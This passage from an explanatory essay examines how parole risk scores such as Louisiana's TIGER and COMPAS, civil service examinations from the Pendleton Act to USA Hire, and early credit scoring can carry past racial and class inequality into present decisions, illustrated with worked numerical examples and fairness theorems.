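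As with Burgess's factors, a prisoner cannot change most of what TIGER counts, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. TIGER gives no credit for anything he has done in prison to reform. ProPublica does not list race among the factors, but Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the history of eugenic criminology, told its reporters that several of them bring racial and class differences into the score. Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people but are convicted more often, and people from poor neighbourhoods have had fewer chances to build a work record. Nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are black, so the score probably excludes many black prisoners, but that figure does not show whether it excludes a larger share of them than of white prisoners.

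The bill's sponsor, state senator Patrick McMath, said the cut-off would help the board deal with a flood of unrealistic applications, but the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Sonja Starr, whose work with Rehavi traced racial gaps to prosecutors' charges, objected that the constitution bars the state from increasing a punishment after the crime, and that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence.

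Parole releases have fallen steeply since Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024. In the two years before, the board held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people (48%). In his first two years, it held 714 and paroled 185 (26%), according to a later analysis by ProPublica. Most of the fall came from the smaller number of hearings, since even at the old rate, 714 hearings would have freed only about 343 people.

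TIGER explains only part of that. Between August and mid-December 2024, at least 70 hearings were cancelled because of a prisoner's score, but the new law also requires three years of clean conduct instead of one. A 2017 reform had temporarily raised the number of people eligible, and that group was already shrinking before Landry took office. The lower approval rate has different causes. Every panel member must now agree to a release, and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members.

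As an exception to the cut-off, the board did not have to require a low-risk score or three years of clean conduct at hearings in August 2025 for prisoners being paroled so they could be deported, ProPublica reported. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, said such a release was "fundamentally different" from sending someone back into the community.

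## Predictions made from biased records

The risk scores that American courts use leave out race, but most of them count age. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, points out that black defendants in American crime data tend to be younger than white ones. That makes age a proxy for race. In a segregated city, a person's address is a stronger proxy. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes a California law that requires disclosure of how pretrial scores weigh each factor and how their risk levels vary by ZIP code.

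Deleting the worst proxies from a score helps less than one might expect, because the score can also pick up old discrimination from the outcome it predicts or from the criminal records it counts. Even an accurate score can pass on the effects of past injustice if that injustice changed how often people commit crimes.

### Arrests, records and real differences

To build a score, researchers need to know which people in the past went on to commit crimes. Nobody has that information, so most scores predict arrest instead. The law professor Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), notes that in 2017 police cleared only 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrest black people for it much more often. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups will use marijuana next year, and police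 will arrest half of the users in one group and a sixth in the other. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group three times as risky (15% against 5%), although both groups use marijuana at the same rate.

A criminal record can mislead in the same way when it serves as a predictor. Suppose police make one arrest for every 20 drug sales in one neighbourhood and one for every 100 in another. A man with two arrests has made about 40 sales in the first neighbourhood or about 200 in the second, but a score gives both men the same points. If researchers could check the score against actual sales, they would see that it overrated the first man. Checking it against new arrests would not reveal the error, because police will arrest both men equally often if they carry on as before.

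Some differences in crime rates are real. In recent decades, rates of firearm homicide have been higher in black communities than in white ones. Mayson attributes such differences to segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity, and rejects the idea of an innate tendency to crime. Stevenson and Cox make a similar point with the example of a starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich. The risk of theft is high, but it comes from the situation, and the sensible response is to feed the person. A score that reflects a real difference is accurate, but a court that relies on it may confine people for longer because of conditions they did not create. Altering the score to hide the difference would make it miss more crimes by black offenders, and because most crime takes place within racial groups, many of the victims would be black.

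A distorted record is often hard to tell from a real difference. In 2017 the black arrest rate was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drunkenness, drunk driving and liquor violations, and about seven times the white rate for murder and robbery. Enforcement clearly explains much of the gap for drugs, but scholars disagree about serious violence. Michael Tonry, whose review of the evidence Harcourt cites, concluded that higher rates of serious crime were the main reason for higher black imprisonment, although the drug war had made the disparity worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. That claim is too broad for homicide, because coroners record deaths whether or not police arrest anyone, and the victims' race gives a rough independent check on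 the arrest data.

### How the criminal record took over

Officials' formulas shrank from Burgess's 21 factors to nine in the Salient Factor Score and then to two, the present crime and the past record, in sentencing grids. Harcourt traces this narrowing and notes that the federal Sentencing Commission consulted the Salient Factor Score when it designed its criminal history categories. The Commission also told judges that education, work record, family ties and a disadvantaged upbringing were irrelevant, or not ordinarily relevant, when deciding whether to depart from the sentencing range. Harcourt thinks officials came to rely on the criminal record because it is the easiest factor to put into a formula; counting a prisoner's convictions is much easier than working out which treatment would reform him.

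The trend has exceptions. *History, Race, and Prediction*, a review of Harcourt's later book *Against Prediction*, observes that the most popular tool of the time, the Level of Services Inventory-Revised, had returned to using many factors. Eight states used the tool.

Parole boards used race openly as a predictor from the 1930s to the 1970s, according to Marquette Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010), which summarises another of Harcourt's papers. Harcourt objects to the newer scores because, he argues, the criminal record has itself become "a proxy for race". Black people made up 23.1% of new state prisoners in 1926 and 51.8% in 1991. A score that counts earlier prison terms will therefore weigh more heavily on black Americans than it would have in the 1920s, whatever its designers intend. For this reason he opposed using risk scores to choose prisoners for early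 release, which he expected to benefit white prisoners most.

### The ratchet

Harcourt also argues that acting on a prediction can create the evidence for it. If police concentrate on the group with the higher recorded crime rate, they will find more crime there, and next year's records will seem to justify concentrating on it even more. He calls this a ratchet effect. The effect requires limited police resources, plentiful crime, and such poor information about true offending that police rely on their own records.

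Harcourt illustrates it with an imaginary city of two million young men, a quarter of whom belong to a minority. At the start, 4.95% of the minority men and 2.02% of the others are offenders. Police make 150,000 stops a year. At first, 45% of those stopped are minority men, which matches the minority's share of offenders. Police then divide each year's stops between the two groups in proportion to the previous year's arrests. Harcourt assumes that every additional arrest takes one offender off the streets.

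| Year | Minority share of stops | Minority share of arrests | Minority offending rate at year's end | Majority offending rate at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% | 4.65% | 2.06% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 4.09% | 2.14% |
| 3 | 82% | 90% | 3.46% | 2.25% |
| 4 | 90% | 93% | 2.90% | 2.38% |
| 5 | 93% | 94% | 2.46% | 2.52% |

By the end of the fifth year the majority offends slightly more, but 94% of the people arrested belong to the minority. The growth comes from a simple relation:

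minority arrests ÷ majority arrests = (minority stops ÷ majority stops) × (minority hit rate ÷ majority hit rate),

where the hit rate is the share of stops that lead to an arrest. If both groups offended equally from the beginning, the last term would be 1. The minority would then account for 45% of arrests every year, with no ratchet, but the records would also never reveal that police were stopping a quarter of the population far too often.

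The premise of limited resources is hard to dispute, since no police force can stop everyone, but the premise of plentiful crime is more open to question. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008), a reply to Harcourt's book, objects that he assumes no deterrence. People who know police are watching them may commit fewer crimes, which would narrow the gap. Harcourt accepts that this could happen and that people outside the targeted group might offend more, but he doubts that most offenders know enough about police targeting to respond to it.

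Whether Harcourt's premise about poor information holds depends on the crime. Victims usually report robberies, so police learn of many without searching for them. Harcourt expects the ratchet to be strongest for offences people seldom report, such as drug possession, illegal gun carrying and tax evasion.

The same reply also argues that Harcourt's imaginary police make an obvious mistake. If they want as many arrests as possible and believe one group offends more, they should target only that group from the start instead of shifting towards it gradually. Real departments may well make this mistake by letting last year's arrest totals guide this year's patrols, but they could avoid it. Police who compared arrests per stop in the two groups would see the gap closing by the fourth year. They could also keep the allocation permanently fixed, but Harcourt asks which year's figures they should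 use, 1926 or 1991.

Harcourt cites evidence from New York that fits the ratchet poorly. In 1998 and early 1999, police there made one arrest for every 9.5 stops of black people and one for every 7.9 stops of white people. At these rates, matching stops to the previous year's arrests would slowly move stops away from black residents. Harcourt suggests that police had already lowered the rate for black people by stopping so many of them. The ratchet is best understood as a risk in policing hidden crimes. A weaker claim needs fewer assumptions. It holds that a department's arrest records cannot correct its own choice of where to look, which is enough to make them a poor basis for a score.

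### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Even with a perfect record of every crime, people could disagree about whether a score was fair. Suppose a score has two levels, and in both group A and group B, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do. The score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in either group. But 75 of every 100 people in group A score high, compared with 25 in group B.

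| Out of 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score high and reoffend | 45 | 15 |
| Score high and do not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Score low and reoffend | 5 | 15 |
| Score low and do not reoffend | 20 | 60 |
| **Non-reoffenders who scored high** | **30 of 50 (60%)** | **10 of 70 (14%)** |
| **Reoffenders who scored low** | **5 of 50 (10%)** | **15 of 30 (50%)** |

Among people who will never reoffend, members of group A are about four times as likely as members of group B to get a high score. The designers can still truthfully say that a high score means the same thing in both groups. The conflict arises because 50% of group A reoffend, compared with 30% of group B.

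Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a better formula would not remove it. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. Call a group's reoffending rate *p*, the average score of its reoffenders *y* and the average score of its non-reoffenders *x*. If the score is calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal *p*:

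p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with every reoffender scoring 100% and everyone else scoring zero. In the example, non-reoffenders average 44% in group A and 26% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result for the error rates of scores divided into high and low, like the one in the table.

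A court could still equalise the errors. To give non-reoffenders in group A the same 14% chance of a high score as those in group B, it could relabel 57 of group A's 75 high scorers, chosen at random, as low. But then 48% of group A's low scorers would reoffend, compared with 20% of group B's. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

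### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 two sides argued over this conflict, at first without agreeing on what it was. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), accused COMPAS, a commercial risk score, of bias against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, the score more often underrated the risk of white defendants.

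Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that ProPublica should have looked at how often people with a given rating went on to reoffend. The score did about equally well for both races by that standard, which is called calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the critics had shown that the score's errors were unbalanced between the races, and the defenders had shown that it was calibrated. Black defendants in the data were recorded as reoffending more often than white defendants, so an imperfect score could not have satisfied both sides.

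Both sides counted new arrests as reoffending, so the theorem does not settle whether COMPAS was fair. If police more readily arrested black people for the same conduct, some of the white "non-reoffenders" had committed crimes that nobody detected. COMPAS could then be calibrated for arrests while overstating black defendants' risk of committing crimes.

In 2026, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used ProPublica's COMPAS data to compare people who were alike in other recorded respects, such as criminal history. Black people's risk scores were 12 to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, and Hispanic people's were 5 to 9% higher. They attribute these differences to race itself, but that conclusion is too strong, because matching can account only for facts in the data, and COMPAS may have used others. They also argue that making a score fairer need not make it worse at predicting violent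 crime, since its measured accuracy reflects only how well it predicts arrests. This is a sound objection to the usual claim that fairness reduces public safety, though without a record of actual crimes it is hard to show that a fairer score predicts them better.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tested whether COMPAS scores track rearrest more closely than they track traits they should not measure. On one measure of error, the scores matched a defendant's youth slightly better than they matched rearrest, but on other measures they matched rearrest better. The evidence that they tracked rearrest better than race was borderline and did not meet the study's standard. A randomly chosen black defendant had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant of another race about 68% of the time. The researchers warn that selection bias in the data limits how far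 their results apply elsewhere.

Results for other pretrial scores are somewhat better. *Man and machine* cites a 2021 review that found they generally predicted about as well for one racial group as for another, though three studies found they predicted less well for defendants of colour. Most of that research tested whether a given score meant the same level of risk across groups. Comparing error rates, as ProPublica did, might have given a less favourable result.

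### Human prediction from the same records

If scores inherit these faults from the records, a judge who reads the same records, including past convictions, may inherit them too, and may add prejudices that nobody can inspect. Mayson compares all prediction to a mirror of the past. Algorithms reflect it more precisely than human intuition does, but both show the same unequal history. She argues that rejecting scores would leave the inequality in place and make it harder to see. Sapir's *Against Prevention?* had earlier made a related objection to Harcourt, that his critique applies equally to human predictions.

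A theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues supports part of this argument because it covers any method of assigning risks, including a panel of judges. If the judges' estimates are calibrated but imperfect, and the groups' recorded rates differ, the judges' errors will be unequal between the groups too.

In a 2018 experiment, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people with no expertise in criminal justice to read short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, which was right roughly 65% of the time. Even when the descriptions left out race, the participants wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did. The disparity must have come largely from the other facts in the descriptions, above all the criminal record.

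Harcourt's history of mental hospitals supports the same conclusion. As commitment came to depend more on how dangerous a patient seemed, the non-white share of patients admitted rose from 18.3% in 1968 to 31.7% in 1978, according to Marquette Law School. Mental health care changed in many other ways in those years, so this shift may explain only part of the rise.

Local knowledge may give human decision-makers an advantage over scores. A judge who knows that police sweep a certain street every weekend can discount two arrests made there, while a score counts them in full unless its designers have allowed for the sweeps. Dressel and Farid's volunteers had no such knowledge, so their experiment could not test whether judges use it well. A flawed score also applies its error to everyone it rates, whereas judges' errors vary between courtrooms.

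Mayson also expects human prediction to produce larger racial disparities than scores do. She acknowledges that the evidence that scores are more accurate is "not watertight" and that researchers urgently need to compare the two methods in practice. The case that humans share the fault is therefore much stronger than the case that they are worse. This comparison does not cover judges who have a score but are free to ignore it.

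Her own remedy is to change what officials predict and how they respond. They should not predict "any arrest" merely because it is easy to measure, and where no fair record of serious crime exists, they should not use predictions to justify confinement. Where the records are good enough, she wants officials to respond to high risk with support whenever they can. Louisiana's TIGER score was originally meant for much the same purpose, but legislators later made it a bar to parole.

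## Hiring by examination in the civil service

An examination ranks applicants by what they can do on the day, so it does not depend on police files or other records. It can still reflect past inequality, because people learn to write and calculate in school, and in the nineteenth century a child's schooling depended heavily on the family's money.

Reformers who wanted examinations for government jobs usually promised both to reward merit and to end patronage, the practice of officials giving jobs to friends, relatives or political supporters. A hiring system can do one without the other. Drawing lots, for example, would end patronage without rewarding merit. Exams measure merit by scores in the subjects tested, so they can end patronage and still shut out capable people who never had the chance to learn those subjects.

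American reformers had models in imperial China, which had chosen officials by examination for centuries, and in Britain, where Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended open competition for the civil service in 1854. *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?* (Moreira and Pérez, 2022) cites historians who credit the Chinese exams with promoting upward mobility, because they replaced appointment from a hereditary nobility. By one estimate, 40 to 60% of the successful candidates came from outside the elite. According to another historian, the English exams of the nineteenth century covered material that only people educated at Oxford or Cambridge were likely to know.

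### What the Pendleton Act required

In July 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, who died that September. The murder gave reformers a powerful example of the spoils system's faults. Republicans also had reason to support reform, since they feared losing the 1884 election and wanted to protect their appointees from dismissal. President Chester Arthur signed the Pendleton Act in January 1883.

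*Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service* (Maffucci, 2026) reports that the Act at first applied to only about 10% of federal jobs, but to roughly 90% by the 1950s. In the Washington departments, it covered clerical and technical posts paying between $900 and $1,800 a year, which made up about 60% of the positions there. It exempted labourers at the bottom and bureau chiefs at the top. Outside Washington, it covered posts paying at least $900 in customs districts and post offices with 50 or more employees.

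Most applicants in Washington wanted to be clerks or copyists, and their exam tested spelling, copying, penmanship and arithmetic. Examiners marked the papers without knowing whose they were. The largest group of applicants had only a "common school" education, the basic schooling that local public schools offered, and 55% of them passed. Private tutors were advertising before the end of 1883.

When a post fell vacant, the Civil Service Commission sent the appointing officer the four names with the highest scores, or three from 1888 onwards. The Act divided Washington posts among the states by population, so names for those posts came from the states with the strongest claim to the next job. The officer had to choose from the list but could pass over the top scorer. He could also ask for a man or a woman, and 85% of those who got Washington posts by exam in the first decade were men. By 1893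 the departments had appointed only 23% of those who had passed.

Under the Act, a new administration could still dismiss almost anyone for political reasons, though not for refusing to do party work or pay part of their salary to the party. But it could no longer fill the covered posts with whomever it liked.

### Educated people without connections

To find out who gained, Moreira and Pérez traced male employees in the Washington departments from the government's published staff lists for 1871 to 1893 to their childhood homes in the census. They compared the backgrounds of men hired by exam with those of men hired for exempt posts, before and after the Act. A general change in who wanted government work should have shown up in both kinds of post.

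| Background of new employees | Change attributed to the exams |
|---|---|
| Family's rank in the national distribution of wealth | up 6 percentiles |
| Father in a profession, such as law | up 5 percentage points |
| Father in a blue-collar job | down 6 points |
| Born abroad | down 4 points |
| Child of immigrants | down 7 points |
| Had himself worked in a profession | up 8 points |
| Black | no detectable change |

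Sons of the richest fifth of families held about 35% of the covered posts before the Act and kept that share afterwards. The next-richest fifth's share of new hires rose from about 15% to 25%, mostly in place of hires from the poorest fifth.

Moreira and Pérez explain this with a simple model in which an official ranks applicants by

α × education + (1 − α) × connections,

and the introduction of exams raises α, the weight on education. Suppose three men, with invented scores out of ten, apply for two jobs.

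| Applicant | Education | Connections | Total under patronage (α = 0.25) | Total under exams (α = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker's son | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Shopkeeper's son | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Labourer's son, active in the party | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Suppose a banker's son, a shopkeeper's son and a labourer's son compete for two civil service jobs. The banker's son gets one under either patronage or exams. The second goes to the labourer's son under patronage and to the shopkeeper's son under exams. Switching to exams ends a political favour, but it also leaves a poor man without a job.

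In the model, poor applicants must have had better connections than middle-class ones, which is surprising. Moreira and Pérez think the likely reason is that party machines gave working-class and immigrant voters jobs in return for votes and campaign work. This fits their data, which show that after the Act, new employees were less likely to come from cities, to have spent their childhood in Washington, or to come from counties that had voted for the party in power.

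Under the model, exams should also hurt the poor most where schooling was most unequal. For each state, the researchers compared school attendance among children from the richest and poorest fifths of families. They used inequality within each state because applicants for jobs in Washington effectively competed only against others from their own state. The shift towards better-off employees occurred in both the more and less unequal halves of the states, but was about twice as large in the more unequal half.

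The study found parents' details for only 12% of the men, which is a weakness. The evidence for the fall in foreign-born employees is stronger, because the staff lists gave birthplaces and no census match was needed. Some of the change may have come from richer people applying once government work became more respectable, but that would not easily explain why the effect varied with inequality in schooling. The effect was largest at first but was still there ten years later, so it did not come only from people needing time to get used to exams.

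The result may not hold for other governments. Kuipers and Sahn found that civil service reform increased immigrants' share of jobs in small and medium-sized American cities. Moreira and Pérez suggest that those cities had weaker political machines, and that their reforms often also gave employees job security, which could have helped immigrants already on the payroll keep their jobs.

Moreira and Pérez found no change in the already low share of black employees after the exams were introduced, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out even small changes. The Civil Service Commission had claimed at the time that black applicants won many more appointments under the exams than under patronage. A study that looked only at race would have missed the exams' other effects on the social make-up of the civil service.

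Whether the exams entrenched an unfair advantage depends on whether the subjects tested mattered for the job. For clerks they plainly did, since clerks spent much of the day copying and recording documents. The unfairness came mostly from unequal schooling, which the exams made a disadvantage for people who might otherwise have got a job through the party.

### The posts below $900

The customs service had been the reformers' favourite example of the harm patronage did. In 1877 an official commission on the port of New York found clerks who performed no duties, and blamed errors and fraud for the loss of up to 40% of the revenue. In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (2021), Moreira and Pérez tested whether exams helped by comparing the 11 customs districts that had at least 50 employees in 1883, and so had to use exams, with smaller districts that did not.

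The exams improved staffing in the posts they covered. New employees in those posts were 9 percentage points more likely to have worked in a profession and 11 points less likely to have come from unskilled work or no listed occupation. Two-year turnover fell by 12.6 points, from a base of about 47%. Nearly all of that fall came when the presidency had changed parties, presumably because officials had less reason to fire employees when they could not give the jobs to their friends.

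But managers also hired more people into posts that paid less than $900 a year, which were exempt from the exam. Before the Act, fewer than 15% of employees in the large districts held exempt types of posts. The Act raised that share by 18 percentage points, and by 26 points among new hires. Some managers lowered salaries or changed job titles to avoid the exam requirement. In Burlington, Vermont, under a chief whom President Cleveland had appointed, the number of posts subject to exam had fallen from 21 to 3 by March 1888. Managers kept their discretion by moving jobs into exempt categories, whereas in sentencing, discretion later shifted from judges to prosecutors.

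Revenue per dollar spent did not measurably improve. The estimates rule out a cut in expenses of more than 17% or a rise in revenue of more than 21%, but not smaller gains. Customs officers may also have applied the tariff more accurately or cleared goods faster, which these figures do not measure. Still, the estimates do not support the Civil Service Commission's claim that the reform had cut the cost of collection by a quarter. In the published version of the study, Moreira and Pérez (2024) attribute much of the lack of improvement to the Act's incomplete coverage. The Act exempted low-paid posts and left politicians to choose each district's top manager, and some evidence suggests that these managers affected results.

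The Washington departments had the same exemption but seem to have avoided this problem. The Commission watched them more closely, and the share of their posts that required an exam stayed at about 60%.

### Photographs and the choice among three

The appointing officer's freedom to choose among the top three names mattered less while the officer knew little about them beyond their scores. From May 1914, under President Woodrow Wilson, applicants had to supply a photograph. The U.S. Civil Service Commission's *Instructions to Applicants* (1915) gave identification as the reason and stated that examiners would turn away anyone who came without a photograph. That reason was plausible, since someone could sit an exam in another person's place, but the photograph also showed the appointing officer the applicant's race.

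If a black applicant had the best score of three, the officer could appoint the second or third. A new name then joined the list for the next vacancy, and he could pass over the black applicant again. The National Postal Alliance, an organisation of black postal workers, later recorded reports of this happening. *The Post Office Department and Jim Crow* (2005), an article from the American Postal Workers Union, quotes the Alliance's official history, according to which successful black applicants had reached the list three times without getting a job. Almost no black applicants were getting posts in the Railway Mail Service. These are reports rather than counts, so they don't show how many people lost jobs because of the photograph requirement, which lasted until 1940.

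Much better data exist on black people who already worked for the government. Wilson had promised black voters "absolute fair dealing", but in 1913 he allowed his departments to segregate their employees, starting with the Post Office and the Treasury. *The Costs of Employment Segregation* (Aneja and Xu, 2020) used staff lists from 1907 to 1921 and took employees' race from the 1910 census. It matched 2,545 black civil servants with white ones of the same sex and similar age who worked in the same bureau for similar pay in 1911.

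After Wilson took office, the pay gap between black and white civil servants widened by 6.9 percentage points. Black employees' careers already tended to stall earlier than white employees' did, and adjusting for that reduces the increase to 3.4 points. Almost all of the increase came from black employees ending up in lower-paid jobs, rather than from lower pay for the same job. Wilson's segregation policy is the most likely cause, because the gap grew most in departments known for segregating early and aggressively, and it did not grow in this way at an earlier change of president or among similar workers in private business.

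The rules on merit hiring had not formally changed. An applicant still had to pass the exam and rank in the top three, but officials chose among those three and controlled what happened to employees afterwards. The Pendleton Act did not cause the discrimination of the Wilson years and may have limited it for a time, but it left officials enough discretion to discriminate without breaking the exam rules.

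### When a test has to fit the job

Fifty years later, black applicants were challenging the tests themselves. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in employment. On the day it took effect in July 1965, the Duke Power company began to require two general aptitude tests, on top of a high school diploma, for new employees in all but the lowest-paid department of a North Carolina plant. Until then it had kept black workers in that department. Statewide, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. White employees hired before the company set these requirements were doing the same jobs well without meeting them.

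In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could break the law without intending to discriminate. If a test or qualification excludes far more black applicants than white ones, the employer must show that it is related to job performance. Hofer and colleagues applied the same standard to sentencing rules. It works better in hiring, because an employer can check whether people with high scores do the job better.

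Congress extended Title VII to federal agencies in 1972. By the end of the decade, the government was using the Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE) to hire for more than a hundred job categories. In 1979 a group of black and Hispanic applicants, including Angel Luévano, sued, arguing that PACE had a disparate impact on them. The two sides settled in the last weeks of the Carter administration, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Luevano v. Ezell*. A court gave the agreement final approval in November 1981.

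Under this consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, the government gave up PACE and created two special hiring programmes. It could introduce new tests, but it had to show that they were valid and let the plaintiffs review them first. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether PACE predicted job performance well enough to justify its effect on black and Hispanic applicants.

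The replacement came in 1990, and by the government's own account it failed. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, writes in *Sunsetting Luevano One Test at a Time* (2026) that managers found the new written test did not bring them good candidates. OPM then turned it into a form on which applicants rated their own skills. The ratings were an even worse guide, because an applicant who claims to be expert at everything will outrank one who answers honestly. In Kupor's view, agencies too often ended up hiring people for their connections, their degrees or their self-assessments.

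Kupor was defending his agency's decision to end the decree and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence about how common such hiring was, though it is what one would expect when a test disappears and nothing reliable replaces it. The Outstanding Scholar Program, one of the decree's special programmes, let agencies hire graduates with high marks outside the usual competition. Luévano says that 70% of the people who used it were white. Payton, in *Luévano Consent Decree determined in 1981 written civil service test unfair*, quotes him defending the decree on the ground that minorities and women were not the only people it had helped.

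### The end of the decree and the tests that followed

In March 2025 the government asked the court to end the decree, arguing that it was unworkable and discriminated by race. In a joint motion on 29 July, both sides agreed that the decree had expired by its own terms, and the plaintiffs dropped the case for good. The judge granted the motion on 1 August and dismissed the government's original request as moot, without ruling on its argument.

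Officials have since overstated the decree's effect by calling it a ban on skills tests. The Justice Department complained in its own motion that new tests needed validation and the plaintiffs' review, and that OPM had failed for decades to meet those conditions. The end of the decree left *Griggs* in place, and applicants can still rely on Title VII, although Bloomberg Law's *Civil Service Test May Return as Trump Allies Eye Bias Standard* (2025) reported that the president's allies also wanted to change the legal standard.

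OPM has not brought back PACE. It uses a set of online tests called USA Hire, which measure different skills for different occupations. It had validated tests for 135 occupations when it issued its Merit Hiring Plan in May 2025. OPM's *Restoring Merit with the Right Civil Service Exam* now puts the number above 400 and says that agencies must rank applicants with a real technical assessment for every competitive job above the junior grade GS-4. In principle, a separate test for each occupation is closer to what *Griggs* requires than one exam for a hundred kinds of work. OPM also began reviewing more than 600 occupations in late November 2026 to update the skills they require, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026).

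Although testing has become stricter, hiring officers now have a wider choice of candidates after the test. In September 2025 OPM replaced the "rule of three" with a "rule of many". OPM's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents this as a way for agencies to consider more qualified candidates. That may be sensible, because a difference of a point or two in an exam score does little to predict who will do the job better. But the more names an officer can choose from, the less the score protects an applicant the officer would rather not hire.

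The officer's knowledge of the applicants then matters more. The Pendleton Act's examiners could not ask questions designed to reveal a person's politics. Recent applicants for federal jobs had to answer an essay question about the president's executive orders. Critics called it a loyalty question. Government Executive reported that federal judge George O'Toole blocked agencies from asking it but found he could not stop them from considering answers they already had. In September 2026, OPM replaced it with a question that is less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions, according to *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers* (Wagner, 2026).

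### A test that left minority hiring unchanged

The best-known evidence that an employer does not have to choose between better workers and more minority workers comes from private business, although the history of PACE might suggest otherwise. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), David Autor and David Scarborough studied a retail company whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a computerised personality test. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the minority share of new employees did not fall. People hired with the test stayed about 10% longer, which the researchers treated as a sign of productivity.

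This can happen if managers already favoured the same groups to about the same degree as the test does. Suppose a store used interviews to hire 20 of every 100 white applicants and 12 of every 100 minority applicants. With the test, it may still hire 20 and 12, leaving the gap unchanged, but choose more reliable people within each group. On this reading, the test neither added to minority applicants' disadvantage nor removed any that already existed.

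Moreira and Pérez offer two reasons why their own results look worse. A private company may have cared about applicants' education even before it used tests, so a test would have changed less there than in an office that had hired for political loyalty. Shop jobs were also less desirable than Washington clerkships, which well-off families had good reason to compete for.

The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Autor and Scarborough looked at the racial makeup of hires, and the Pendleton Act exams had no detectable effect on that either. The losses Moreira and Pérez found were among poorer families and immigrants, whom a count of minority hires could miss.

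In both cases, the effect of a test depended on how employers had been choosing before, and the same applies to USA Hire. A gap in scores between black and white applicants would not be enough to show that the new tests reduce black hiring. That would also require knowing whom agencies hired when applicants rated themselves.

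## Lending by credit score

As with hiring tests, the effect of credit scores depends on how lenders chose borrowers before they had them. In the early 1970s American lenders read credit reports, but they also weighed an applicant's sex, age, personal history, references and "reputation" (Ritter 2012, *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?*). They often told single, divorced or widowed women to find a male relative to co-sign a mortgage. Many counted only half or less of a working woman's wages, even when she was the family's main earner. If a bank lent two and a half times a couple's income, a husband earning $9,000 a year and a wife earning $7,000 could borrow up to $40,000, but only $31,250 if the bank counted half of her pay.

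Some lenders already used scorecards, but mainly to train inexperienced staff. The loan officer scored each consideration, including reputation, and added up the scores, so personal opinions still affected the total.

In mortgage lending, racial discrimination was also federal policy. During the Depression the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, an agency that refinanced troubled mortgages, mapped more than 200 cities and marked in red the neighbourhoods it considered riskiest. Nearly all black neighbourhoods were red, and refusing to lend in such areas became known as redlining. The economist Price Fishback and colleagues have shown that the agency made most of its loans, including loans in black neighbourhoods, before it drew the maps, so the maps may have mattered less than their fame suggests.

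The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured new mortgages, probably did more harm. In the 1930s its *Underwriting Manual* told appraisers to rate a house's location on eight weighted features. Protection from "adverse influences", which included "inharmonious racial groups", made up 20% of the rating. As with Tibbitts's parole form, an appraiser could mark down a house near black families without being prejudiced himself. Later reformers therefore had to undo rules like these as well as loan officers' discretion.

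### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The campaign for a federal law against credit discrimination began with women's complaints. A national commission on consumer finance heard many accounts of women who could not get credit, and its report at the end of 1972 set off a debate in Congress. The commission was less sure that lenders discriminated by race, because differences in income might have explained the differences in lending. In 1974 Congress banned credit discrimination only by sex and marital status, because many members thought a narrow bill would pass more quickly. In 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance.

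The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, which divide lenders' methods into two kinds. One is a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". A lender must build such a system from the records of good and bad borrowers in a reasonably recent period, use accepted statistical methods and check periodically that it still works. The rules class every other method as "judgmental", including a loan officer's opinion and a scorecard based on guesswork.

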